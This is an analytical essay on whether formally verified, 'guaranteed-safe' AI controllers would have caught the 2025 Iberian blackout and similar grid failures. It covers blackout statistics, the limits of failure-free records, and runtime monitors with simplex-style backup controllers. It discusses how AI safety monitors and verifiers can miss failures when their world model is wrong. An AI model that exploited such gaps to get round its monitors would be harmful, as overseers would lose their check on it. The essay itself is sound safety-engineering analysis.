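As for ignored warnings, EPRI writes that Spain's grid had repeatedly exceeded its voltage limits and that overvoltage had frequently disconnected generators and customers. Bialek (2026) writes on a slide that the rise in voltage "was NOT unexpected". These warnings concerned a type of event, and do not show that anyone ignored a calculation made on 28 April that predicted the collapse. Operators and regulators had time to act on them, and Bialek blames institutions for the delay. He argues that Spain built renewable plants quickly but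 paid less attention to adapting how it ran its grid, and did not use the voltage control that those plants could provide.

Some of the cascade can't be sorted, because the panel could not establish why most of the 928 MW disconnected. The reasons for the loss of the smaller plants a minute earlier are also unknown.

Most of the causes that can be sorted would have made a guarantee's assumption false, so the blackout supports the first premise of the argument. But few of them were beyond existing knowledge. Broken promises and slow switches are ordinary problems, and the physics that links load to voltage is in textbooks. The first oscillation is the strongest candidate for a gap in knowledge. Bialek writes that engineers understand single inverters well but don't yet understand what happens when thousands work in parallel.

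### What a verifier would have certified that morning

Suppose an AI system had been running the Spanish grid and had proposed the same remedies for the oscillations that the operators used. Its world model contains the lines, the transformers and the usual list of contingencies. In the model, generators follow the rules and plants stay connected below 435 kV. The system's safety specification requires the transmission grid's voltage to stay within legal limits, even after the loss of any one component.

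The verifier would probably have approved the remedies, and its automatic proof would have made the operators more confident in the same mistake. The voltage stayed within its limits afterwards, and the planning studies had found no N-1 violations. The specification's upper limit would not have exposed the problem in time, because about 2,000 MW of generation had disconnected before the transmission voltage passed 435 kV.

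Red Eléctrica argues that the blackout resulted from a combination of factors that "go beyond the N-1 criterion". There was indeed more than one loss, but the Granada transformer was a single component, and most of the losses that followed were not separate accidents. A grid is not secure against a single loss if that loss causes another.

Dalrymple's example of a safety requirement, a minimum voltage, would not have caught an overvoltage. Most of the operators' measures pushed the voltage up, so they would have met the requirement easily. He was only illustrating what a requirement looks like, and any engineer writing a full specification would include an upper limit too. Still, the example is typical of the field, since people who write specifications tend to start with the failures they have already seen. Bialek notes that researchers had paid much less attention to high voltage than to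 low voltage, which had seemed to be the main danger.

A more cautious world model would let each generator absorb any amount of reactive power from zero to its full target, and let each relay trip at any voltage that its unknown settings might allow. With so few plants controlling the voltage, the AI system might then have been unable to prove that the grid was safe, and the verifier would have blocked its proposal. But blocking it at 12:19 would not have helped much, because the grid has to keep running while its controller looks for a better plan, and the oscillations would have continued. Gas-fired plants take too long to start, although EPRI asks why nobody brought hydroelectric plants online.

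Such a refusal would have been far more useful the evening before, when the Andalusian unit became unavailable. If no plan for the next day was provably safe without a replacement unit, Red Eléctrica would have had hours to find one. This is probably the blackout's best case for guaranteed-safe AI, but it depends on a model that never assumes generators will perform as their operators say they will.

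### The reply that engineers could have modelled it

Defenders of guaranteed-safe AI can say, with good evidence, that the blackout discredits a particular model and not the use of models. According to Power Magazine, the Expert Panel's own simulations show that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. ENTSO-E says the technology for the solutions already exists.

Albustami and Taha have built a method that would look for such cascades in advance. For each possible event, they calculate how much the voltage would rise at every overvoltage relay before slower controls could respond, and divide this by the relay's remaining margin:

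K = voltage rise at the relay / remaining margin

If K is below 1, the event cannot trip that relay within the study period. In the example of the neighbouring plants, the second plant has K = 3.3/3 = 1.1, so it trips. If a fast device nearby could absorb an extra 50 Mvar in time, the net loss would fall to 115 Mvar and the voltage rise to 2.3 kV. K would be about 0.77, and the cascade would stop there. The method also searches for the cheapest such action.

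The method was tested on four standard test grids and on an artificial grid with 2,000 nodes that reproduces the mechanism of the Iberian blackout. It flagged every event that caused a further trip within the period, and it never declared a plant safe that then tripped in that time. If the data about a relay are too poor to justify a conclusion, the method reports that instead of assuming the plant is safe. A verifier that followed this rule would be much harder to mislead than one that assumed every plant met the legal limit.

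These results show that the mechanism can be modelled, but they are weaker evidence that someone would have modelled it in time. Albustami and Taha developed the method after the blackout, knowing the Expert Panel's findings, and tested it against other simulations. The method covers only cascades of overvoltage trips, not overloaded lines or collapses caused by low voltage. An operator would need the settings of thousands of relays to use it in Spain. Even after the blackout, the panel had serious difficulty getting good data from several Spanish companies, despite its legal authority.

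So the reply refutes the claim that no model could have covered the blackout. It does not show that a guarantee issued on 27 April 2025 would have covered it, because that guarantee would have used the model available then. Critics need only the weaker claim that models tend to miss the next serious failure, even if engineers can add it to the model a year later.

### Four earlier blackouts

Spain might be a special case, since Bialek believes that Britain, Ireland and Portugal have adapted better to renewable energy. Four well-known North American blackouts had quite different triggers.

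| Blackout | Assumption | What happened | Main kind of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydro-Québec, 1989 | The devices that held up the voltage would not all fail together | A solar storm sent stray currents through the grid, seven of the devices shut down within about a minute, and some 6 million people lost power | Missing condition |
| North-eastern US and Ontario, 2003 | Lines were clear of trees, and operators would see trouble coming | Lines touched trees while alarms and a state estimator were out of action | Broken assumption |
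| Arizona and Southern California, 2011 | Lower-voltage lines had little effect on the main grid | The loss of one major line overloaded them, and about 2.7 million customers lost power | Missing condition |
| Texas, 2021 | Even in extreme cold, demand would peak at about 67 gigawatts | Demand was heading for about 77 gigawatts while cold shut down power plants and gas supplies, and over 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power | Ignored warning, and a modelling error |

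The 2011 case is the closest to what critics of guaranteed-safe AI have in mind. Federal investigators concluded that the grid had not met the N-1 criterion even before the first line failed. The operators did not know this, partly because their studies left out lower-voltage equipment and how it would respond.

Texas fits the argument least well. After a similar freeze in 2011, federal investigators recommended that owners protect their plants against cold, but many did not. The planners also underestimated demand, but an accurate forecast would not have kept the plants from freezing. During the storm, operators deliberately disconnected millions of customers and so avoided a collapse of the whole grid, which could have taken weeks to restore.

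The solar storm of 1989 is the clearest example of a condition missing from the model, yet engineers had known for decades that such storms could disturb power grids. In these cases, as in Spain, the model left out something that specialists elsewhere already understood. Consulting more specialists would therefore help, but someone would still have to decide which of their many concerns to include in the model.

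These five blackouts are famous because they were large and investigators studied them closely, so they can't show what share of all failures are edge failures. Hindsight also makes it easy to find something a model left out. Some of Spain's relays were probably just as badly set on 27 April, when there was no blackout. To judge how dangerous a gap in a model is, researchers would need to know how often the same gap existed on days when nothing went wrong.

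## What blackout statistics and long records show about rare catastrophes

Most blackouts never get a long investigation and are recorded only as an entry in a database. Estimating how much of the total harm comes from large blackouts requires those entries too. Researchers have closely studied one set of them, which covers North America from 1984 to 2006. Utilities had to report a disturbance if, for example, it cut off more than 50,000 customers for at least an hour, or 300 MW of demand for more than 15 minutes. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the continent's grids, published the reports.

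The data are patchy. Most of 1998 is missing, and NERC's database gives the size of a huge blackout in the western United States on 10 August 1996 as zero. *Large Blackouts in North America* (Hines, Apt and Talukdar, 2009) lists it at 12,500 MW. *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) puts it at 30,390 MW, based on an expert account.

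### How quickly blackouts become rarer with size

Both teams found a power-law tail, a pattern in which the probability of large events falls so slowly with size that they can account for much of the total harm. Above some minimum size s₀, the chance that a blackout exceeds size s is roughly

P(size > s) = (s / s₀)^(−a)

With a = 1, one in ten of the blackouts above 1,000 MW also exceeds 10,000 MW, and one in thirty exceeds 30,000 MW. Under an exponential distribution, every extra 1,000 MW would cut the chance of a blackout that large by the same factor. If that factor were a half, only one in 512 would exceed 10,000 MW and fewer than one in 500 million would exceed 30,000 MW. A planner who assumed an exponential distribution would therefore ignore the largest blackouts.

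To estimate a, both teams used a method published by Aaron Clauset and colleagues. It tries many starting sizes, fits an exponent to the blackouts above each one, and keeps the starting size whose fitted curve is closest to the data. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart, 2020) later applied the same method to federal reports from 2002 to 2018.

| Data | Exponent a, size in MW | Exponent a, size in customers |
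|---|---|---|
| Carreras and colleagues, North America, 1984–2006 | 1.16 ± 0.10 | 0.82 ± 0.05 |
| Carreras and colleagues, western grid only | 0.98 ± 0.10 | 0.92 ± 0.11 |
| Carreras and colleagues, eastern grid only | 0.82 ± 0.06 (poor fit) | 0.84 ± 0.07 |
| Hines and colleagues, North America, 1984–2006 | 1.2 ± 0.1 | 1.14 |
| Nesti and colleagues, United States, 2002–2018 | – | 1.31 ± 0.08 |

A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. The estimates for North America differ partly because Hines and colleagues scaled up older blackouts to account for growth in demand and population, and partly because the teams cleaned the data differently. The fits also use few events, such as 102 blackouts for the western grid.

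### Which sizes do most of the harm

Suppose the cost of a blackout grows as s to the power b. Between s and 2s, the number of blackouts is proportional to s^(−a) and the cost of each to s^b, so the expected harm from that band is proportional to s^(b − a). Each doubling of size therefore multiplies a band's share of the harm by

2^(b − a)

Large blackouts dominate if b is greater than a, and small ones dominate if it is less.

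Check which kind of exponent a paper reports is necessary before using it in this formula, because some exponents describe the chance of exceeding a size and others describe the probability density, which falls one power faster. An exceedance exponent of 1 is equivalent to a density exponent of 2. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (Hartmann, Deng and colleagues, 2023) collects density exponents of about 1.6 to 1.8 for blackouts measured in unsupplied energy in New Zealand and China. Carreras and colleagues state that theirs are exceedance exponents, and those of Hines and colleagues are too. With a = 1 and b = 1.5, each doubling multiplies the harm by 1.41. Someone who mistakenly used the density exponent of 2 for a would get 0.71 and conclude that large blackouts hardly matter.

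The value of b is harder to establish than that of a. If a blackout's cost is proportional to the energy that customers go without, it depends on how long the blackout lasts as well as how many megawatts are cut off. Carreras and colleagues estimate that the duration of large blackouts grows at least as fast as the square root of their size, which gives b = 1.5. Hines and colleagues found no correlation between size and duration in the same years, which gives b = 1. They warn that duration records are poor, since utilities restore customers gradually and often report only when the last customers got power back.

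The table starts with 100 blackouts between 1,000 and 2,000 MW and counts the harm from each of them as 1.

| Size in MW | Number, a = 1 | Harm, b = 1.5 | Number, a = 1.2 | Harm, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2,000–4,000 | 50 | 141 | 44 | 87 |
| 4,000–8,000 | 25 | 200 | 19 | 76 |
| 8,000–16,000 | 12.5 | 283 | 8 | 66 |
| 16,000–32,000 | 6.25 | 400 | 3.6 | 57 |

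Under the first set of assumptions, the largest 3% of these blackouts cause 36% of the harm. Under the second, the largest 2% cause 15%. So even under the assumptions least favourable to the critics of guaranteed-safe AI, a small fraction of blackouts causes a large share of the harm, though these assumptions do not support the claim that the largest blackouts cause more harm than all the others combined.

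Carreras and colleagues also estimated the harm directly from the western data, without a fitted exponent. With b = 1.5, blackouts above 1,000 MW did almost 12 times as much harm as those between 100 and 1,000 MW. With b = 1, they did two to three times as much. When the team added one hypothetical blackout of the entire western grid, about 150,000 MW, to the 22 years of data, the estimated harm from large blackouts rose almost fivefold with b = 1.5. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether a blackout that has never happened is very rare or practically impossible, and nobody knows which.

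### Storms also fill the tail

A heavy tail of blackouts need not mean a heavy tail of edge failures. Of the 15 largest North American blackouts in the data of Hines and colleagues, ten were due to hurricanes, ice or other storms. When a hurricane knocks down thousands of poles, customers lose power however accurate the operator's model is. The other five blackouts were cascades, including those of 1989 and 2003, and they account for just over half of the lost megawatts on the list. The cascades are much better evidence about models than the hurricanes are, but five events are too few to fit a curve to.

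Storms also cause most of the hours without power on local networks. According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Hurricanes in 2024 led to the most hours without power* (2025), major events such as hurricanes caused 80% of the hours that American customers spent without power in 2024. Over the previous ten years, such events left the average customer without power for nearly four hours a year.

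Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, examined these local outages at five utilities in the Northeast and Midwest. They grouped overlapping outages into events and assumed that cost was proportional to the customer hours lost. The exceedance exponents for cost were between 0.73 and 1 at four of the utilities and 1.47 at the fifth, which was mainly urban. With an exponent of 0.73, a band's share of the harm rises by about 20% with each doubling of cost.

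With an exponent of 1 or less, the average cost has no limit unless the largest event is capped. Ahmad and Dobson capped it at a month-long total blackout and found that four of the utilities would still need at least a hundred times more data to estimate the average cost as reliably as the average logarithm of the cost. They therefore recommend using logarithms. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2026) uses them in an index of customer minutes lost that a utility can calculate from a few years of records.

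The index is stable because it gives less weight to the worst events. An event 100 times the threshold for a large event adds 4.6 to the sum, and one 10,000 times the threshold adds 9.2, only twice as much, although customers lost 100 times as many minutes. Its stability makes the index useful for comparing years, but it can't replace an estimate of expected harm.

### Whether large blackouts have become rarer

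Hines and colleagues tested whether large blackouts became less frequent between 1984 and 2006, as improvements in computers and control equipment would suggest, and found no decrease. After adjustment for growth in demand, the median number of blackouts above 300 MW was 11 a year up to 1995 and 17 a year from 1996. Excluding blackouts caused by hurricanes, ice storms, earthquakes and tornadoes, the median rose from 9 to 13. They did not conclude that blackouts had become more frequent, because utilities may have started to report smaller ones more fully.

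This weakens the case for crediting models with the low number of blackouts, since control rooms had much better models at the end of the period than at the start. But the grid also changed, and better software may have prevented a steeper rise.

Later figures point to more outages, mostly because of weather. Climate Central's *Weather-related Power Outages Rising* (2024) attributes 80% of the major American outages reported from 2000 to 2023 to weather. KANW's *Weather-related power outages on the rise across the country* (2024) describes an analysis of the same years that found about twice as many major outages in the last decade as in the first. *Data-Calibrated Climate Outage Stress Testing for Joint Power-Communication Networks* (2026) reports a strong upward trend in climate-related outages from 2015 to 2023, with a peak in 2021, although it may count some events more than once.

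The trend is not uniform. Ankit, Liu and colleagues conclude in *U.S. Resilience to Large-Scale Power Outages in 2002–2019* that the South and the Northeast became more resilient to natural hazards over that period. None of these newer sources separates cascades from storm damage well enough to show whether edge failures have become more or less common.

### Why the tail is heavy

One explanation is that grids drift towards a critical load, at which a single failure can set off a cascade of any size. Demand grows and uses up spare capacity until blackouts become more frequent. Utilities then build new lines, which restore spare capacity, and demand starts to use it up again. Physicists call this self-organised criticality. If this explanation is right, past blackouts should influence later ones. Carreras and colleagues found mild signs of such influence in the eastern data but only weak and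 inconclusive signs in the western data.

Nesti and colleagues propose a simpler cause for the power law in blackout sizes, which is the sizes of cities. A cascade splits the grid into islands, some of which have too little generation. The shortage in an island depends mostly on its largest city, and city sizes also follow a power law. The exponent is 1.37 for American cities, close to the 1.31 for blackouts. In simulations on a model of the German grid with moderately loaded lines, nearly 98% of blackouts involved only one disconnection that cut off customers. If the critical-load explanation were right, we would expect many small steps instead.

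The match between 1.37 and 1.31 is less convincing given the older data, where the exponents for customers ranged from 0.82 to 1.14. City sizes also can't explain the heavy tail at one of the utilities Ahmad and Dobson studied, which serves fewer than 12,000 customers in Muscatine, Iowa. But that tail also reflects how long customers waited for repairs, so it may have a different cause from the tail in transmission blackout sizes.

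Highly optimised tolerance is another possible explanation. Designers spend limited resources on protection against the failures they expect, which makes those failures rare but leaves the system vulnerable to others. Hartmann and colleagues find that this explanation fits how long component outages last, while the timing of outages looks mostly random, with some traces of self-organisation. They conclude that nobody has a full explanation yet.

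What operators should do depends on which explanation is right. If city sizes are the cause, Nesti and colleagues expect network upgrades to make large blackouts only modestly less likely, and they suggest spending more on local generation and storage to help people get through blackouts. If grids drift towards a critical load, extra capacity helps only until growing demand uses it up.

Drift would also explain why, as Carreras and colleagues report from earlier work, some measures that prevent small blackouts can make large ones more likely, sometimes after a delay. Suppose a line overloads every few summers and cuts off one town. An automatic controller learns to reroute power around it, so the town keeps its supply and the utility never rebuilds the line. If demand grows by 2% a year, the network has to carry about 35% more after 15 years, and when a failure finally occurs, the grid has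 much less spare capacity. Some measures do protect against blackouts of all sizes, but a fall in small failures is not enough to show that a new controller has made the grid safer. If a verifier approved every reroute because each met the safety specification, the operating record would show few failures until the large blackout.

### What failure-free years can prove

On the western grid, a blackout above 10,000 MW occurs about once every 11 years on average. If such blackouts occur at random, the chance of a decade without one is e^(−10/11), or about 40%.

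In general, suppose that a system has the same chance p of failing each year, independently of other years. The chance that it gets through n years without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an event hasn't occurred in n years, the 95% upper bound on its annual rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, n years without the event would occur less than 5% of the time. Britain's regional grids have operated as one national system since the late 1930s without a total blackout. For about 90 years, the bound is 3/90, or one total blackout in 30 years. The true rate may be far lower, but we can't infer that from the absence of total blackouts alone.

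To support a claim that the chance of failure is less than 1 in 10,000 a year, the record would need about 30,000 years without a failure. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 47,000 years. Three hundred grids would accumulate 30,000 years in a century, but their records could be combined only if the grids were similar enough to count as the same system and failed independently. Grids that use the same relays and share the same weather don't fail independently.

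Counting smaller units than years, such as line losses, doesn't lower the yearly bound. The imaginary grid survived 10,000 line losses in 20 years, so the bound is 3/10,000 per loss. At 500 losses a year, the yearly bound is 500 × 3/10,000, or 0.15, the same as the 3/20 we get by counting years.

### Why testing cannot reach very low rates

In 1993 the computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed how little a clean record proves about safety-critical software, such as the programs that fly an airliner. They used Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a prior, a statement of how plausible each failure rate is before the evidence comes in. If every rate is equally plausible at the start, then after n years without failure, the chance of getting through another m years is

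n / (n + m)

A system that has run for 20 years without failing thus has only an even chance of running for 20 more without failing. Its chance of failing in the next year is 1 in 21, and that chance falls to 1 in 10,000 only after 9,999 years without a failure. This is less than the 30,000 years above because it comes from averaging over all the possible failure rates, not from setting a bound on the rate.

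Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in the same year. Aviation engineers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. To show this by the 3/n rule, a test would have to run for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. With 1,000 computers running in parallel, the test would still take about 340 years, and any substantial change to the software would require starting the test again.

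Butler and Finelli pointed out that running two separately written programs side by side doesn't avoid the long test. If each program fails once in about 32,000 hours and they fail independently, both fail together about once in a billion hours. But engineers would have to demonstrate that independence by measuring how often both programs fail together, which takes as long as the original test. Butler and Finelli also had good reason to doubt that the failures would be independent. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately, and different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

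### How a proof can shorten the wait

Other evidence can reduce the number of years needed. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Littlewood and colleagues set out in 2011, combines an operating record with the few things an assessor can justify in advance. It assumes the worst about everything else, so the assessor doesn't have to say how plausible every possible rate is.

Suppose that, because of a proof, an assessor is confident to degree θ that a system can't fail in the relevant way at all, and wants to be 95% sure that the yearly rate is below p. The worst remaining case is that the system has a rate just above p, because that misses the target while producing as few failures as possible. A system with that rate has a chance of about e^(−pn) of getting through n years, while a perfect one always does. After n failure-free years, the confidence that the target is met is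 at least

θ / (θ + (1 − θ) × e^(−pn))

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for n gives the following figures for p = 1 in 10,000.

| Confidence in perfection at the start, θ | Failure-free years needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 51,400 |
| 50% | 29,400 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 94% | 1,900 |
| 95% | 0 |

A convincing proof greatly shortens the wait for enough evidence of safety, but nearly all the assurance then comes from the proof, not the record. Fifty years without a catastrophe raise a starting confidence of 90% to only 90.04%.

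The method gives a more encouraging result if the assessor only wants a low chance of failure in the coming year. The worst case is then a rate close to 1/n, because a much higher rate would probably have caused a failure already and a much lower one would add little risk. With θ at 90%, the chance of failure next year is at most about 0.04/n. After 50 years without a failure, that is about 1 in 1,270, compared with 1 in 51 on Littlewood and Strigini's assumption that all rates are equally plausible. Reaching a target of 1 in 10,000 would take about 390 years, which is still too long to wait but much less than the 9,999 years required on their assumption.

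This is a real argument for combining proofs with experience, and defenders of guaranteed-safe AI could use it. But they would have to justify θ, which generally can't be higher than their confidence that the world model is sound. Years of operation can correct an assessor's overconfidence only if the model's errors have had a chance to cause problems.

### When the conditions change

All these calculations assume that the chance of failure stays the same from year to year. Carreras and colleagues tested this using the waiting times between blackouts and found that a slowly changing rate fit the data but a constant one didn't. The fitted rates varied by a factor of about two on the western grid and eight on the eastern grid. Some of this variation may come from better reporting, but it is large for a quantity that the 3/n rule treats as fixed.

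Old records become less useful for estimating a system's current failure rate when the system changes in a way that affects that rate. If there is a 5% chance of such a change each year, the current system is on average only about 20 years old. A century without a catastrophe then supports an upper bound of roughly 3/20 per year on today's rate, rather than 3/100.

Grids are changing, and records from before they had many data centres or generators that use inverters provide very little evidence of how often these will cause a blackout. Power Magazine reports that a line fault in Northern Virginia in July 2024 caused 60 data centres to drop 1,500 MW of demand, and that a second incident followed within a year. NERC regards this as a new risk that planners have largely not prepared for. It also counted ten major events since 2016 in which generators that use inverters unexpectedly cut their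 output, by more than 15,000 MW in total.

Deliberate attacks are another change. They caused 0.7% of the large blackouts from 1984 to 2006, according to Hines and colleagues. Ankit and colleagues classify almost a quarter of the incidents they studied in the western region from 2002 to 2019 as human attacks. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the later reporting rules cover attacks that cut off few customers. Attackers can also change methods after each failure, so there may be no stable rate to estimate.

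Even if nothing changes, ordinary years may not test the part of the model that matters. Suppose a solar storm strong enough to threaten a grid comes once every 50 years on average. A 20-year record then has a 67% chance of containing no such storm, and so no direct evidence about whether the grid would survive one.

### Failures that leave nobody to record them

Blackouts normally enter the record because customers, meters and investigators are still there afterward. Nobody would be left to record a catastrophe that killed everyone, so the collider analysis could not rely on the Earth's survival alone as evidence of safety.

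If 1,000 planets each had a 10% yearly chance of a fatal catastrophe and another 1,000 each had a 1 in 10,000 chance, about five planets in the first group and 995 in the second would survive 50 years. Historians on every surviving planet would have a record of 50 years without a fatal catastrophe. If they applied the 3/n rule, they would all conclude that the yearly risk is below 6%, and the historians on the five dangerous planets would be wrong. The rule normally works because a high-risk system will probably have a failure on its record, but in this case nobody survives a failure to read the record.

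The same effect can distort estimates of disasters that people sometimes survive. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed it in 2010 and called it the anthropic shadow. If a disaster has probability P in a given century and kills everyone with probability Q when it happens, the share of surviving histories that contain it is

P × (1 − Q) / (1 − P × Q)

With P at 10% and Q at 90%, this is about 1.1%, so survivors who estimate the risk from how often the disaster appears in such histories will put it at about a ninth of its true value.

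Philosophers disagree about how far to correct for this. In the example, 995 of the 1,000 surviving planets are in the safe group, so someone who knows only that their planet has survived might reasonably think it is probably in that group. On this view, survival is evidence of low risk. The opposing view is that survival can't favour either hypothesis, because nobody could have observed anything else. The two sides disagree about whether a person should reason as if drawn at random from all the people who might have existed, or take the existence of observers as given.

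Neither view helps much with a new technology, because its record is short. Even if survival counts fully as evidence, 20 years without a catastrophe only bounds the risk at about 15% a year. Smaller failures that people survive can be more informative, because they can happen often enough to count and they leave evidence of what went wrong. But extrapolating from them to the largest failures is risky. Hines and colleagues calculated the size of a blackout that American grids should expect once in 100 years, and got 186,000 MW with an exponent of 1.2. Lowering the exponent to 1.15, well within its margin of error, raised the result to 233,000 MW.

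## Whether monitoring and backup controls catch what the model misses

Power grid operators can find out that a model is wrong before a blackout happens. A control room compares its model with meter readings every few minutes, and the sum J in state estimation becomes suspiciously large when the two don't fit. Defenders of guaranteed-safe AI want a similar check on the systems they certify, and this is their main reply to the problem of edge failures. If a runtime monitor found that observations no longer agreed with the model, a simpler and more cautious backup controller would take over.

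Engineers call this arrangement the simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops fighter jets from flying into the ground. Its backup is a single fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) point out that the safety standard ISO 21448 also calls for detecting when a system has left the conditions it was designed for and falling back to safe behaviour. But their survey of four fields, including power systems, found that engineers seldom combine runtime monitoring with formal proofs.

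### A backup plan that is always ready

In the original simplex design, engineers have to prove in advance that the backup controller is safe. Damare, Roy and Smolka (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, proved this for a microgrid, a small local grid, whose main controller was a neural network. Their proof used a barrier certificate, a function that defines a region of safe conditions the system cannot leave while the backup is in control. Their design kept the microgrid safe even under attacks on the neural network.

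A proof like this is hard to find for a complicated backup. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, therefore proposed a design in which nobody has to trust either controller. The advanced controller may act only while the backup can still bring the system to safety. Each cycle has five steps:

1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
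2. The backup controller writes a plan that starts with that command and then brings the system to safety.
3. A decision module uses a model of the system to check whether the plan is safe indefinitely, whatever disturbances the model allows.
4. If it is, the module stores the plan in place of the previous one. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module keeps the previous plan.
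5. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan and keeps the rest for the next cycle.

For example, a driverless train might be moving at 20 metres a second, make a decision every second and need 200 metres to stop. Each plan is to carry on for one second and then brake. When the train is 225 metres from the end of its track, carrying on would leave 205 metres, so the module accepts the plan. A second later, carrying on again would leave only 185 metres, so the module rejects the new plan and brakes as the old one specified. The train stops with 5 metres to spare. It would also have stopped if the advanced controller had crashed or commanded full speed.

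The proof of safety is short. The system starts with a safe plan, and the module replaces a safe plan only with another safe plan, so a safe plan is always stored. A module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this proof but would be useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the advanced controller keeps full control if its commands always leave a way to safety and the other two components always recognise that way.

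The design was tested on simulated F-16s flying towards one another across a circle, with imperfect neural networks as the backup. In a test with three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other, well under the standard minimum of 500. With the decision module enforcing a limit of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet with three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet with 15.

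These aircraft flew according to the same equations that the module used to check the plans, so the tests show that the design can handle bad controllers but not that it can handle a bad model. Mehmood and colleagues accept that the method needs an accurate model when there is uncertainty, but they don't find this too burdensome because conventional control theory needs one too. For edge failures, though, the model's accuracy is in doubt. In the earlier example, the train on wet leaves would overshoot by 45 metres while following an approved plan. To prevent this, a monitor would have to notice the poor braking sooner.

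### How short certified periods help

In a reply to critics, Ammann points out that in this design the proof about the advanced controller can cover a very short time, perhaps two steps, because it only has to show that the backup can still recover the system. The bounds on the future therefore stay narrow.

However, each certified period must also include the time the backup needs to take effect. Suppose the city's demand is 775 MW and may rise by 6 MW a minute, and its battery can keep imports within the limit as long as demand is at most 850 MW. The AI system needs a new approval every 5 minutes. If the backup is a generator that takes 10 minutes to start, each proof has to cover 15 minutes, in which demand could reach 865 MW, so no valid proof exists. If the backup can disconnect customers within a second, each proof has to cover only slightly more than 5 minutes, in which demand stays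 below 806 MW. A fast backup therefore lets engineers make more cautious assumptions and still prove that imports will stay within the limit.

### Three conditions for catching an edge failure

Monitoring and backup control can catch an edge failure only if the departure from the model is observable, there is time to act, and the backup is safe in the new conditions.

Monitoring can detect some departures from the model long before they do damage. The repaired line that would take 53% of the city's power after an outage already takes about 36%, instead of a third, when all three lines are working. With imports of 790 MW, it carries 285 MW instead of the expected 263 MW, and an ordinary meter would show the difference. But a badly set relay in a power plant doesn't affect any reading until the voltage reaches the relay's threshold, so someone would have to inspect or test it to find the error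 earlier.

The monitor has to detect the departure, and the backup has to take over and have an effect, before the damage occurs. How much time they have depends on how fast the failure develops. A control room that repeats its analysis every five minutes may have time to deal with an overheating line but not with a cascade that takes 20 seconds.

Whether a safe backup exists depends mostly on the system. A train can stop, and the aircraft in the simulations could fly in circles that never crossed. But shutting down a grid would cause the blackout that the backup is meant to prevent, so the backup must keep the power flowing, often through the same lines and power stations whose behaviour the model got wrong.

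In the earlier calculation, the total risk was about 101 in a million, and all but 1 in a million came from an unsound model. Suppose that, in the cases where an unsound model would otherwise lead to harm, the monitor has a 90% chance of detecting the departure, there is then a 90% chance of having time to act, and the backup then has a 90% chance of working. These controls would prevent 0.9³, or about 73%, of those cases, reducing the total risk to about 28 in a million. This is a large reduction given that each part is fairly unreliable, but the risk is still far above the certified 1 in a million.

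### Load shedding as a backup for the grid

Grids have long used automatic load shedding as a backup of this type. Relays disconnect a first block of customers when the frequency falls to a set threshold, which is 48.8 cycles a second in Great Britain. If the frequency keeps falling, other relays disconnect further blocks at lower thresholds.

In the earlier example, a shortage of 1,200 MW made the frequency fall by 0.25 Hz per second. Disconnecting 900 MW of demand would leave a shortage of 300 MW and slow the fall to about 0.06 Hz per second. Disconnecting a second block of demand could stop it. The relays work without information about why generation is short, so they can respond even when nobody has foreseen the cause.

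Three well-documented events show load shedding working. The figures are approximate.

| Event | Power shortage | Lowest frequency | Demand disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain, 9 August 2019 | 1,900 MW of generation lost | 48.8 | 900 MW, from 1.1 million customers |
| Western Europe, 4 November 2006 | 9,000 MW | 49.0 | 17,000 MW, from 15 million households |
| North-western Europe, 8 January 2021 | 6,300 MW | 49.7 | 1,700 MW, from industrial customers |

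In 2019 lightning struck a British transmission line, which was back in service within seconds. But an offshore wind farm and part of a gas-fired power station shut down at almost the same time, and many small generators disconnected. The operator was holding about 1,000 MW of reserve, enough to cover the largest single loss it had planned for but not these losses combined. Load shedding stopped the fall in frequency, and all the customers cut off had power again within about 45 minutes.

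In 2006 a German grid operator switched off a line over the River Ems to let a cruise ship pass underneath, without running a full N-1 calculation for the new conditions. When another line came close to its limit, operators tried to relieve it without simulating the effect, and its load increased. The line tripped, and the failures that followed split the European grid into three parts. The western part no longer received enough power from the east, but load shedding kept it running. Operators rejoined the three parts within 40 minutes.

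The split of January 2021 began when a device connecting two sections of equipment at a Croatian substation tripped. Investigators later recommended that operators include such devices in their security calculations. The customers who lost power in France and Italy had contracts that allowed them to be cut off in an emergency, and the grid was reconnected after about an hour.

These events are the best evidence that a backup can catch what a model misses. In each, people had either left something out of their calculations or acted without calculating, and simple relays prevented a much larger blackout. The good record of grids is therefore partly due to protection that works even when the grid model is wrong.

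Load shedding also relies on assumptions, and some are becoming less reliable. In 2019, relays in Britain disconnected about 900 MW of demand, but demand on the transmission grid fell by only about 350 MW, probably because more small generators shut down at the same time. Disconnecting a neighbourhood also disconnects its solar panels, so if it is exporting power on a sunny day, cutting it off makes the shortage worse.

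### Why it could not help in Iberia

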